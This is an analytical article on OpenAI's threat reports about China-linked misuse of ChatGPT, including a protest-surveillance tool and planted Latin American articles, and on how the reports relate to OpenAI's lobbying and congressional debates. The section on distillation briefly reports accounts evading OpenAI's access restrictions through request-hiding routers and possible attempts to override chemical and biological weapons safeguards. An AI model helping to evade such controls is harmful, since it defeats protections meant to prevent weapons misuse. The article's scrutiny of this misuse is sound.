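# OpenAI's threat reports on China and its policy advocacy in Washington

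## What did OpenAI report about Peer Review and Sponsored Discontent?

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, has published reports since February 2024 on people who misuse its models. Several of the best-known cases involve operators in China. Over the same period, OpenAI has asked the US government for laws, export rules and infrastructure support, arguing that "democratic AI" must prevail over authoritarian AI. Critics say the reports serve that lobbying. Whether they are right depends on what the China cases established and how, if at all, those cases figured in OpenAI's policy proposals and the debate in Congress.

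OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, released on 21 February 2025, describes two of the cases. In the case OpenAI named Peer Review, people probably working in China used ChatGPT to write sales material and fix code for a tool meant to track protests in the West. In Sponsored Discontent, people probably working in China used ChatGPT to insult a dissident and to write anti-American articles that Latin American news sites published.

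### How OpenAI investigates

OpenAI periodically publishes threat reports on accounts it has banned for malicious use. These uses include scams, hacking, surveillance and influence operations (coordinated attempts to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them). By June 2026 the reports had covered 61 operations. OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team writes them. Its principal investigator, Ben Nimmo, is a former journalist who co-founded the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and later led threat intelligence at Meta. Nimmo wrote the February 2025 report with Albert Zhang, Matthew Richard and Nathaniel Hartley. Zhang, who focuses on misuse from China, came to OpenAI from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank.

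The investigators can see what users type into ChatGPT and what the model returns. They also look at the language of an account's prompts, when it is active, what else its user asks about, and what the user inadvertently reveals about themselves. Then they search the open internet for posts that match text the model produced.

The opinion in a post does not show whether the post is part of an influence operation. In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), a recorded talk with Zhang, Nimmo gave the example of a tweet supporting a political candidate. A voter who asks for help with the wording is using the tool normally, but someone associated with Chinese law enforcement who asks for almost the same tweet, for a fake American account to post, is interfering in an election. Nimmo said investigators therefore have to test whether the user could be an ordinary person with an opinion, then present their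 evidence internally for approval.

Outsiders can check only part of what OpenAI reported, because it publishes its conclusions, some screenshots and sometimes a list of matching posts or articles, but not the logs. It did not say how many accounts it banned in Peer Review or Sponsored Discontent. It attributed Peer Review to China based on "behavioral patterns and other findings" but did not describe the other findings.

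OpenAI's investigators also cannot see what users do outside its products. In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), a conversation with the CNN journalist Jim Sciutto, Nimmo explained that some users draft a project plan in ChatGPT and intend to carry it out with a different model. OpenAI sees the plan but cannot tell whether anyone built the project. Nimmo also described an influence operation that went quiet for about ten weeks after OpenAI banned it, then resumed without OpenAI's models. Months later Anthropic, a rival developer, reported that it had caught the same operation.

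### What OpenAI means by democratic AI

The term has a definition of sorts in OpenAI's *AI in America* (2025), the "Economic Blueprint" that the company addressed to US policymakers in January 2025. Democratic AI there means AI shaped by "the values the US has always stood for", and OpenAI lists three principles under that heading:

- a free market, with fair competition that drives innovation;
- freedom for developers and users to direct AI tools as they see fit, in exchange for following common-sense safety standards and answering for it when they don't;
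- keeping governments from using AI to gather power and control their own people, or to threaten or coerce other countries.

The last of these principles bears on the China cases. The Blueprint's wording would bind any government, including the American one, but the introduction to the February threat report refers to "authoritarian regimes" instead of governments. None of the principles mentions a model's nationality. Nimmo conflated democratic AI with American AI when briefing reporters on the February report. *OpenAI bans accounts appearing to work on a surveillance tool* (2025), a Bloomberg story reprinted in The Star, quotes Nimmo referring to "democratic or US-based AI" and "US-built AI, democratic AI". That shorthand doesn't quite fit Peer Review, where the surveillance tool itself seems to have run on an American model.

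### Peer Review

The Peer Review accounts prompted ChatGPT in Chinese during mainland Chinese business hours. The volume and variety of the prompts looked like people typing rather than an automated script running. OpenAI thought more than one person may have used one of the accounts.

The operators used the model like a search engine to look up American think tanks, and politicians and officials in Australia, Cambodia and the United States. They also had it translate and analyse screenshots of English-language documents. Some of these announced protests in Western cities for the rights of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. Others seemed to concern diplomacy in the Indo-Pacific, and OpenAI could not determine whether they were authentic or how the operators had got them. The operators also generated comments about US politics and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China,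 occasionally in the voice of an English speaker called "Thompson". OpenAI did not find those comments online.

News coverage focused on the tool, which the operators called the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". They asked ChatGPT for detailed descriptions of it, which read like sales pitches. According to the descriptions, the tool took in posts and comments from X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit and picked out conversations on Chinese political and social topics, especially calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China. It was meant to provide the results to the Chinese authorities. The operators also had the model proofread claims that Chinese embassies, and intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and elsewhere, had already received their findings.

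OpenAI observed people writing these claims but said it could not verify any of them. The text was marketing copy, and a vendor selling a surveillance product has an obvious reason to exaggerate who already uses it. The claims may still be true, but the only public evidence that reports on Western protests reached Chinese security services is the operators' own advertising.

The evidence that someone was trying to build the tool is somewhat better. A separate account in the cluster used ChatGPT to debug and modify code that appeared designed to run it. The model specified most often in the code for analysis and text generation was "llama3.1:8b", the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. This is an American open-weight model, whose trained parameters Meta releases for anyone to download and run. The code called it through Ollama, a program for running such models on one's own computer.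 The same account mentioned two Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen and an unspecified one from DeepSeek. It also produced what looked like a year-end performance review, in which the user claimed to have written phishing emails for clients in China. OpenAI saw no sign that AI was used for those emails.

OpenAI saw no evidence of the tool running on its own models, and it did not know whether, how or where anyone had deployed the code. The operators used ChatGPT for editing, debugging and promotional text. A ban could end that help, but it could not stop them from running a copy of Llama on their own machines. OpenAI wrote that assessing the impact would require input from others, including operators of open-source models, though Meta would ordinarily have no record of how people use the copies they download.

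Meta replied, according to The Star, that if the operators had used Llama, it was probably one of many models available to them, including Chinese ones. Nimmo did not know why the operators named so many models. "Maybe they wanted to break up their signal," he told reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools*.

In a policy argument, Peer Review is fairly good evidence that somebody in China wanted to use AI to watch Western protest movements and thought there was a market for it. It is not an example of Chinese-built AI endangering Americans, because the main model in its code was American and free to download.

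### Sponsored Discontent

More of the second cluster's activity was visible outside ChatGPT. Its ChatGPT accounts also prompted in Chinese and were active during mainland Chinese office hours. Among other things, they generated short comments, mostly in English, attacking Cai Xia, a dissident who once taught at the Central Party School of the Chinese Communist Party. The operator asked for replies to Cai's tweets and videos. Some disputed Cai's expertise on Taiwan or Chinese history, and others alleged visa irregularities. Accounts posing as Americans and Indians posted the comments on X, where they had few followers and attracted minimal engagement.

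OpenAI noted that this activity resembled "Spamouflage", a long-running Chinese influence operation that Nimmo had identified and named in 2019, and that without other evidence it might have classified the case as Spamouflage. But the same accounts were also producing long articles in Spanish. The operator took publicly available Chinese-language articles and asked the model to translate and expand them. News sites in Latin America often published the results the same day. Output peaked before the 2024 APEC summit in Peru. The articles presented homelessness, fentanyl, political violence and other American problems as signs of a failed society or failed leadership, and criticised both main US parties.

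OpenAI listed 19 published articles that matched text from the accounts. Fourteen appeared in Peru, six of them in the newspaper *La República*. Two appeared in Mexico, two in Ecuador, and one in Spain. These articles are the most solid evidence in either case because anyone can look them up. The link between them and the comments about Cai rests on OpenAI's logs, so readers cannot reconstruct it themselves. Nimmo told Axios that the investigators could not have connected the tweets to the articles without seeing the AI use.

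Almost all the sites credited the articles to one individual, and some bylines tied that person to Jilin Yousen Culture Communication Co, which OpenAI believed to be a Chinese company. OpenAI also thought the sites may have received payment for publishing the articles. One article, on the Peruvian site Wapa, was labelled "patrocinado" (sponsored), and the operator had used ChatGPT to translate references to receipts from a Latin American news organisation. This evidence makes payment likely for at least some of the 19 articles, but it does not show that all of them were paid for or who supplied the money.

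OpenAI gave the operation Category 4 on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised before joining the company. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* sets out six levels, according to how far an operation travels:

1. It spreads in one community on one platform.
2. It spreads in one community across several platforms, or in several communities on one platform.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
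4. It breaks out of social media and mainstream media amplify it.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

Category 4 is high for these reports. The Iranian and Ghanaian influence operations in the same document both got Category 2. OpenAI explained the rating by the wide readership of the news sites, but it could not independently determine how many people engaged with the articles. A sponsored item deep in a popular site may have had very few readers. The comments about Cai contributed nothing to the rating, and alone would probably have rated near the bottom of the scale. The articles also did not break out of social media in the ordinary sense, since the operators placed them with news sites directly. If the operators paid for the space, the rating reflects what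 they could buy more than what editors or readers found persuasive.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 workshop paper, argues that Nimmo's scale suits operations that seek to go viral but works poorly for those that can succeed without wide exposure. A rating on the scale, whether high or low, should therefore not be treated as a measure of harm.

OpenAI also wrote that this was the first time it had observed a China-origin influence operation planting long articles in Latin American media to criticise the United States. The claim is narrower than it sounds, because *Peru*, Alberro's Freedom House country report on 2019 to 2021, had already described Peruvian outlets distributing pro-Beijing content through special inserts and op-eds. The new element was the combination of concealed coordination, AI translation and anti-American articles.

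### From "China-origin" to "state-linked"

In both cases OpenAI concluded that the operators "likely originated in China", which is a judgment about their location. Prompts written in Chinese during office hours in China are decent evidence for this, and suggest that the operators were doing a job, but they don't show who employed them. The Peer Review operators could have worked for a security agency, a contractor with security clients, or a firm that exaggerated its sales material in the hope of winning such clients. The sales copy seems to fit a vendor better than an agency, though OpenAI did not draw that conclusion. In Sponsored Discontent, the furthest lead was a company name in a byline, and OpenAI made no finding about who, if anyone, had hired the company.

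Neither case established that the Chinese state directed the activity. Given the targets, it is reasonable to suspect state involvement in both, and the report's introduction encouraged that suspicion by presenting the cases as a guide to how "the P.R.C. or other authoritarian regimes" may use AI. But OpenAI has used firmer language when it had more evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) tied one account to "an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement". OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) judged that one group probably worked for a private company with provincial government clients, but said that OpenAI could not establish the affiliation of another group's operators.

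Other accounts dropped much of OpenAI's hedging. The New York Times' *OpenAI Uncovers Evidence of A.I.-Powered Chinese Surveillance Tool* (2025) opened with evidence that "a Chinese security operation" had built the tool. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists "Chinese state-linked actors" and the Chinese Communist Party as having deployed it, although OpenAI did not know whether anyone had. Human Rights in China's *Beijing Exploits Western AI to Wage Global Information Warfare* said that OpenAI had found the Party itself using ChatGPT.

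OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), published that October, returned to Peer Review and still described a tool that "the operators claimed" was for the Chinese security forces. But it put that sentence in a section about individuals "apparently linked to PRC government entities", a description OpenAI had not applied to the Peer Review operators in February.

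## Did OpenAI use the reports in its policy submissions?

OpenAI did not cite the threat reports or name Peer Review or Sponsored Discontent in its main policy submission of 2025. On 13 March, three weeks after the February report, it sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) fifteen pages of proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Chris Lehane (2025), then OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, signed them.

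Lehane did cite other OpenAI publications. A first-page footnote refers to a company study of ChatGPT use in education, and the text links to the Economic Blueprint and a company document about an event with the national laboratories.

The submission's argument about China rests mainly on DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that had released its R1 reasoning model in January. Lehane treated R1 as a sign that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. He compared DeepSeek to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and warned against building on its models in critical infrastructure, because the Chinese Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate them. He wrote that Chinese law obliges DeepSeek to hand over user data on demand, and that its models more readily explain how to commit identity fraud or steal intellectual property, linking to a Cisco evaluation for the latter claim.

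The first two dangers are things Beijing could do, but Lehane gave no example of Beijing doing either. The point about user data applies to people who use DeepSeek's own app or online service. A company that runs the model on its own servers need not send DeepSeek any data. Lehane also called DeepSeek "state-controlled" without giving a source.

All of this is about the risk of using a Chinese model, whereas the February cases are about people in China using American ones. Lehane may have left the cases out for that reason, though a short deadline or a separate drafting team would explain the omission just as well.

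### The shared wording

The submission and the February report share some language. Both contain a version of the third principle of democratic AI, and OpenAI credited the Economic Blueprint in both.

| | Lehane, March 2025 | OpenAI, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the principle covers | "government use of AI tools" | "use of AI tools by authoritarian regimes" |
| Conduct at home | "to amass power and control their citizens" | identical |
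| Conduct abroad | "to threaten or coerce other states" | identical |

Lehane kept the Blueprint's broader wording, and the difference matters because OpenAI wanted more business from the American government. In the same submission, he proposed custom models, trained on classified data, for tasks such as geospatial intelligence. He did not explain what the principle would forbid American agencies to do with them.

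Because the Blueprint came before both documents, the overlap does not show that either drew on the other. However, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the threat report of 5 June, directly cites the OSTP submission, referring readers to it at the start for the company's views on democratic AI. The report then repeats the "authoritarian regimes" version of the principle, not the version Lehane had sent to OSTP. The October edition, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), has similar wording, and OpenAI was still opening with "democratic AI" in June 2026.

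OpenAI also published its summary of the submission (OpenAI, 2025) and the web version of the February report (Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) under "Global Affairs" on its website, with the report also labelled "Security". OpenAI evidently wanted readers to see the cases as part of its argument about democratic AI, but the submission contains no sign that they influenced what it asked the government for.

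### Would the cases have supported the requests?

Lehane used competition with China to justify most of his requests. Peer Review and Sponsored Discontent would have supported fairly few of them.

Lehane's first request was preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. AI companies that volunteered to work with the federal government on testing and on sharing information about risks would get liability protections, including relief from state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year and gave California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024, as an example of the rules he had in mind. He argued that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, which would leave the American companies with the compliance costs. Neither case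 supports or weakens that argument, because OpenAI did not report that any state law had hindered its investigators or helped the operators.

In the same part of the submission, Lehane asked the government to give AI companies classified threat intelligence about foreign states. The cases fit this request best. OpenAI's investigators could not tell who employed the Peer Review operators or whether Chinese embassies had really received the operators' findings, and an intelligence agency might know. But Lehane's examples were cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and Chinese economic espionage. He did not mention influence operations or surveillance of dissidents.

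On export controls, Lehane proposed to keep the three tiers of the AI diffusion rule, which dated from the last days of the Biden administration, and to move more countries into the top one:

- Tier I would take in countries that commit to democratic AI principles and present a relatively low risk of letting American chips leak to others.
- Tier II would consist of countries with a record of failing to stop such leaks.
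- Tier III would be China and a few countries aligned with it, and they would have no access to "democratic AI systems".

The cases offer some support for Tier III, since keeping the operators off ChatGPT would have made their work harder. But Peer Review also shows that such a rule might achieve little, because the tool's code mostly called a small version of Llama. Export controls on advanced chips would hardly affect a model that small, and a change of tier could not take back copies that people already have.

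A model's country of origin also doesn't determine how people use it, since somebody apparently chose an American one to watch protesters for an authoritarian state. It did matter in practice who ran the model, because OpenAI could close only the accounts on its own service. Axios made a similar point when the report came out, saying that as open models improve, operators may move more of their work to them and become harder to detect.

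If Peer Review supports any policy, it is probably one on the release of open-weight models. Lehane largely avoided that subject. He called the choice between open and closed models "a false choice" and wanted open ones to be readily available in countries building on American technology. He wrote that any controls on model weights should balance protecting American intellectual property against spreading American models, and he did not include misuse by authoritarian governments as a factor in that balance.

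Lehane also wanted the United States to coordinate global bans on AI infrastructure aligned with the Chinese Communist Party, including Huawei chips. Security rules for data centers in Tier I countries could exclude Chinese equipment, as well as models that violate privacy or create security risks. Peer Review is poor evidence for these bans because the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek were marginal to it, and so is Sponsored Discontent, because the text that OpenAI traced came from ChatGPT. A related proposal, to stop those data centers from serving the intelligence missions of Tier III states or human rights violators, is closer to the facts of Peer Review, although a program built around a small local model does not need a large data center.

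The cases of the surveillance vendor and the planted newspaper articles are irrelevant to the copyright and infrastructure requests. Lehane wanted the government to defend the view that training on copyrighted works is fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. If Chinese developers had unlimited data and American ones did not, he argued, "the race for AI is effectively over". On infrastructure, he backed tax credits, loans and government guarantees, and proposed special zones with faster permits and a law to speed up power lines and pipelines. He warned that without quick action, investors' money would go to projects shaped by the Chinese Communist Party.

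His last requests were for federal agencies to adopt AI faster, and he based them on China's targets for using AI in its administration, security services and military. Peer Review might be an example of such use, but only if the vendor's sales copy is accurate.

### Lehane's own case, and the objections

Lehane publicly defended the proposals with an argument about market share and dependence, which did not rely on misuse of ChatGPT in China either. In Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*, he compared the moment to 1944, when the United States set out to build the world's financial system on the dollar. He wanted Washington to use its lead in AI, and access to its exports, as leverage to get other countries onto American "democratic rails".

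It also assumes that what is good for American AI companies is good for democracy, as the tier system shows. Countries would qualify for Tier I partly by committing to use AI in ways that "promote more freedoms for their citizens". But Lehane set out no test of whether they were doing this, and he explicitly framed the plan around the size of the market that American companies could serve. A government could buy American systems, guard its chips and still use AI to watch its critics. His ban on serving human rights violators would help only if someone enforced it even against valuable customers.

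Sherwood News ran a blunter headline, "America needs to be more like China to beat China at AI". The submission gives that reading some support. Lehane listed Beijing's ability to marshal money, energy and data as an authoritarian advantage, then asked Washington for help with all three. A tax credit is different from state control of industry, and a democracy can subsidise power lines without becoming less democratic. Still, these proposals are much more about American AI than democratic AI.

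### Later submissions and letters

OpenAI continued to use the phrase with Congress. In a letter to a House working group on AI and energy, described that June in Nextgov/FCW's *Inside OpenAI’s wishlist for the House AI-Energy working group* (2025), the company called for "the backbone of democratic AI leadership". The letter was about electricity, grid security and outpacing China.

Lehane (2025) wrote to OSTP again on 27 October but did not cite the threat report OpenAI published that month, which had a section on abuse linked to China. This time his argument about China was about an "electron gap", as China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 and the United States 51. He asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts a year, wider tax credits, a strategic reserve of raw materials and secure data centers for classified government work. He also repeated the offer of voluntary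 cooperation in exchange for preemption. In the one bullet point that came close to the subject of the threat reports, he suggested that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation should contribute to assessments of "nation state and other sophisticated malicious uses of AI".

Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the October letter, writing to OpenAI that she was concerned the company was "laying the groundwork for government guarantees" for AI. The loan guarantees in the letter were for manufacturers, so her reading goes slightly beyond that text. But Lehane had also asked for a manufacturing tax credit to cover AI data centers, and in March he had explicitly endorsed government guarantees for AI infrastructure. The dispute did not involve the threat reports.

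Lehane (2026) wrote to the four leaders of the House and Senate on 26 May 2026, asking them to secure a "strategic compute" supply of chips, data centers and energy for national security agencies. He warned that frontier AI in adversaries' hands could "help create potent new threats". He cited no threat report, though one would have been an obvious source for that warning. Four of the letter's six footnotes lead to pages by OpenAI or its chief executive, Sam Altman, so he was generally willing to cite in-house material.

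### The distillation evidence

OpenAI did give Congress evidence of another kind of Chinese misuse of its models, distillation, or training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. On 12 February 2026 it sent a memo to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories (Bloomberg, in the Taipei Times, 2026). According to a Reuters story in The News International, OpenAI had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees developing ways around its access restrictions, including third-party routers that hid where requests came from. OpenAI also wrote that DeepSeek employees had developed code to collect model outputs automatically.

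*OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, adds that the memo mentioned unauthorised resellers and possible efforts to override ChatGPT's safeguards on chemical and biological weapons. FDD's summary does not mention either of the February 2025 cases or any threat report.

As in its threat reports, OpenAI watched accounts and judged who was behind them, and the memo's allegations are similarly hard for outsiders to check. But distillation threatens OpenAI's own business, whereas Peer Review threatened protesters, so the memo's evidence also supports the company's commercial interest. That does not make the evidence false, but it is a reason to want independent confirmation.

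The complaint that a rival learned from OpenAI's outputs is also awkward alongside the fair use request, in which OpenAI asks to learn from other people's works without permission. The two positions are compatible, since the complaint is partly about evading access controls and the request is about copyright, but authors who never agreed to the use of their work may not find that distinction very satisfying.

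Politicians and policy analysts readily used this evidence. The Select Committee had already used OpenAI material in its 2025 report on DeepSeek, which quoted a letter from an unnamed OpenAI executive, according to CyberScoop. FDD used the 2026 memo to argue for more support for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that works on AI security. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited the memo to the committee that April. The memo was titled "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI", so OpenAI's slogan did reach Congress together with evidence about China, but that evidence was about copying, not surveillance or propaganda.

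### The House report of November 2026

The Select Committee returned to the subject on 20 November 2026, when its chairman, John Moolenaar, and the chairman of the House Committee on Homeland Security, Andrew Garbarino, published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the inquiry covered the models' origins, training and possible unauthorised distillation.

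It is hard to establish whether the chairmen drew on OpenAI's work. In their foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, they wrote that they had consulted "frontier AI developers", but did not name them there. They also relied on an unnamed American developer's finding that the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese company under US export restrictions, could build complete cyber exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. That developer may well have been Anthropic, which makes Mythos Preview.

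The chairmen had government evidence of distillation. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) traces that finding to a September advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. According to Stan's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), the advisory accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and listed the models each had targeted. The agencies probably needed American developers' help to compile that list, and OpenAI had been raising the issue privately since soon after R1 appeared. Its information may therefore have reached the committees indirectly, though this route is a guess.

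Like Lehane in March 2025, the chairmen compared Chinese AI to Huawei and worried about critical infrastructure. But the comparison is not distinctive to OpenAI, since the House Intelligence Committee had warned about Huawei in 2012 and the chairmen cited that warning. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the chairmen's sources as hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories.

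The case studies in Bot Mutiny are nearly the reverse of Peer Review, in which operators in China had apparently picked an American model for surveillance. Airbnb, an American company, used customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese model, for customer service. It ran them on infrastructure in the United States, where, Bot Mutiny reports, an assistant handled about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day.

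The chairmen would reply that a downloaded model still carries its developer's training. They cited research finding that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt involved politically sensitive topics. That is a better reason to care about a model's origin than anything in Peer Review, and the appropriate response is to test particular models. The chairmen recommended such testing, but they also wanted to bar Chinese models from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure and, with narrow exceptions, from federal systems.

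## How did a report on data center opposition enter the debate in Congress?

On 10 June 2026, OpenAI published *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*. The report describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, whose users produced posts against American data centers, tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI has a direct commercial stake in the subject because it needs data centers to train and run its models, and by then it had spent more than a year asking Washington for help in building them. Some members of Congress were also looking for proof that China was stirring up local opposition to data centers. Neither Peer Review nor Sponsored Discontent had been so closely related to a current dispute in Congress.

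### The two operations

OpenAI named the first operation Data Center Bandwagon. The operators prompted ChatGPT in Chinese for short comments and images about electricity costs, mostly aimed at Americans. Some comic strips dealt with a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available in a future year. Working from a regional newspaper's story, the operators asked for content arguing that demand from data centers and AI was raising capacity prices and that ordinary households would pay. Accounts on X, most of them probably fake, posted the material alongside links to real news stories.

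The complaint had some factual basis. Several of the posts linked to coverage of an auction held by PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States. The auction cleared at the price cap and still fell short of PJM's reliability target, according to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. OpenAI did not call the claims about electricity prices false.

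OpenAI thought the operators probably belonged to the social media team of a private Chinese technology company that works for provincial governments. It did not name the company or say which client, if any, had ordered the posts about data centers.

The team also tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad, including Li Ying, known as "Teacher Li", though ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on Li. The operators posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States to encourage a former Chinese police officer living there to expose the country's "dark side". One of the team's internal reports set out a plan for Facebook that involved everyday personas, backup accounts and paid advertising, but the results were much less professional than the plan.

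The second operation, Tech and Tariffs, had little to do with data centers. Its operators generated comments and cartoons that presented US tariffs as an attempt to dominate technology, and they told ChatGPT to depict President Trump but leave out Xi Jinping. They also produced antisemitic content and attacks on dissidents. Some of their prompts concerned petitioners, police incidents and crowds in Shanghai, and used the vocabulary of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish who employed the operators.

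OpenAI linked this operation to a set of X accounts whose supposed owners complained, from late 2025, that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data. It called the complaints "entirely false". None of these accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI based the link on their behaviour on X. They repeatedly amplified the Tech and Tariffs accounts, and once, accounts from both sets quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. This makes it fairly likely that the same operator ran both sets, but a match between a post and a ChatGPT log would be stronger evidence. As with distillation, OpenAI also had its own interest in the finding.

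### Why OpenAI thought a failed campaign mattered

OpenAI did not claim that either operation had worked. It put the activity in Category 1, the lowest level of the Breakout Scale, and wrote that most of the posts got little or no observable engagement. It argued that the operations should still be taken seriously because they show what Chinese operators want and which messages they are trying out.

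OpenAI compared the attack on its reputation with earlier campaigns against rare earth companies. In 2022, the Spamouflage network used fake accounts to disparage Lynas, an Australian company planning a processing plant in Texas, and then targeted a Canadian and an American producer. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute and Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, both concluded that the network aimed to hurt competitors of China's dominant rare earth industry. OpenAI noted that the complaints about ChatGPT data followed a meeting at which Communist Party leaders had recommended making AI a priority in the next five-year plan, much as the previous plan had prioritized rare earths.

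The comparison is reasonable about motive, since a slower American AI industry would plainly suit Beijing. But the timing is weak evidence that anyone in Beijing gave an order, particularly since OpenAI could not say who employed the operators. The comparison also fits the attack on OpenAI better than it fits the data center posts, which OpenAI described as being about electricity bills in general and not singling out a company.

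### The sequence in Washington

The claim that China was behind opposition to data centers reached Congress before OpenAI's report did. Its main source was Sam Lyman of the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank. On 18 May, Lyman published a report on Chinese state media, foreign donors and American nonprofits.

On 4 June, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, wrote to the FBI and White House advisers, relying on Lyman's report and another from Power the Future, a right-leaning energy group. Committee Republicans claimed "strong evidence" that foreign influence campaigns were partly responsible for the opposition. But Portuondo (2026) pointed out in *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* that the two reports described funding relationships and similar messaging, and did not establish that any foreign government had coordinated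 directly with an American campaign. Trump said the same day that he was "not worried about it".

| Date (2026) | Who | Action | Cited OpenAI's report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Guthrie and two subcommittee chairmen | Asked for a briefing by 18 June | No, it came out later |
| 10 June | Senator Tom Cotton | Asked the Justice Department to investigate | No |
| 10 June | Representative John Moolenaar | Issued a statement and promised further investigation | Yes |
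| 15 June | FDD, the think tank | Called for sanctions on Chinese contractors and officials | Yes |
| 21 July | Representative Lance Gooden and five colleagues | Asked the Justice Department to investigate advocacy groups | Yes, in a footnote |
| 15 September | Sam Lyman, before a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee | Testified about foreign influence | Apparently not; cited X |

Cotton wrote his letter on the day OpenAI published its report, but he did not use OpenAI's findings. The letter's two footnotes cite Lyman's report and a 2023 New York Times article about Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai who funds left-wing nonprofits (Office of Senator Cotton, 2026). Cotton wanted to know whether groups in Singham's network had broken the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people doing political work for foreign interests to register.

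Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, used OpenAI's report fairly carefully. His committee's press release, *Moolenaar* (2026), attributes the posts to "individuals in China" and acknowledges "legitimate questions about data centers". It also credits OpenAI with finding "no authentic engagement", a phrase that is not in the report. OpenAI said more cautiously that neither campaign seemed to have gained much, so the error, if anything, makes the operations look weaker.

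FDD described OpenAI's findings less carefully. OpenAI had written that "PRC-origin influence operators" were testing narratives against AI infrastructure. FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026) replaces the operators with "Beijing" and leaves out OpenAI's finding that hardly anyone engaged with the posts. Its main proposal, to sanction influence contractors and the officials who hire them, suits an operation that a contractor probably ran, but the government would first need the company's name, which OpenAI had not published.

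Gooden's letter (Office of Representative Gooden, 2026) relies on OpenAI's report for more than the evidence supports. Its first footnote cites the report for a sentence about the extent to which foreign-linked entities may be shaping the debate, but OpenAI had found an attempt to shape it and no sign of success. Everything more specific in the letter comes from Lyman and other sources. The letter's requests to the Justice Department concern foreign money, nonprofits and unregistered lobbying, while OpenAI's report does not mention Singham, foreign donors or any American advocacy group.

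In *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Rosen (2026) used the report to accuse two members of Congress, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, of giving Beijing "unwitting assistance". The two had proposed a moratorium on data centers. Rosen called China an "extraordinarily influential force" in the debate, but conceded near the end that China's campaign seemed to have had little effect.

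At the September hearing, according to IANS's *China targets US AI buildout* (2026), Lyman cited a newer source, an August announcement by X about a network of suspected Chinese accounts. He also said that Singham's network had contributed to delays or reductions affecting about $23.6 billion of proposed AI infrastructure. He warned the subcommittee against treating every opponent of data centers as part of a foreign campaign. IANS does not mention OpenAI, but at least some of OpenAI's findings probably reached the hearing indirectly, because X and OpenAI had found the same operation.

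### Who saw the posts?

X had said it found a "bot farm" of about 200,000 accounts, of which 200, or 0.1 percent, were posting about American AI and energy policy. Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* quotes the statement at length. X did not disclose how it had tied the accounts to China, how many people had seen the 200 accounts' posts, or what the rest were doing. X's owner, Elon Musk, also builds data centers for his AI business.

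Darren Linvill, co-director of the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, searched an archive of suspended X accounts for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January. At least 59 accounts had posted without any engagement. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," he told Business Insider, as The Next Web reported.

Linvill also recognised some of the posts from OpenAI's report, and Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* noted that the illustrations were the same. X's announcement is therefore good evidence for OpenAI's claim that the campaign existed, but it should not count as evidence of a second one. Linvill's search covered only one hashtag and 59 accounts, less than a third of the 200 that X counted, so some of the others may have done better.

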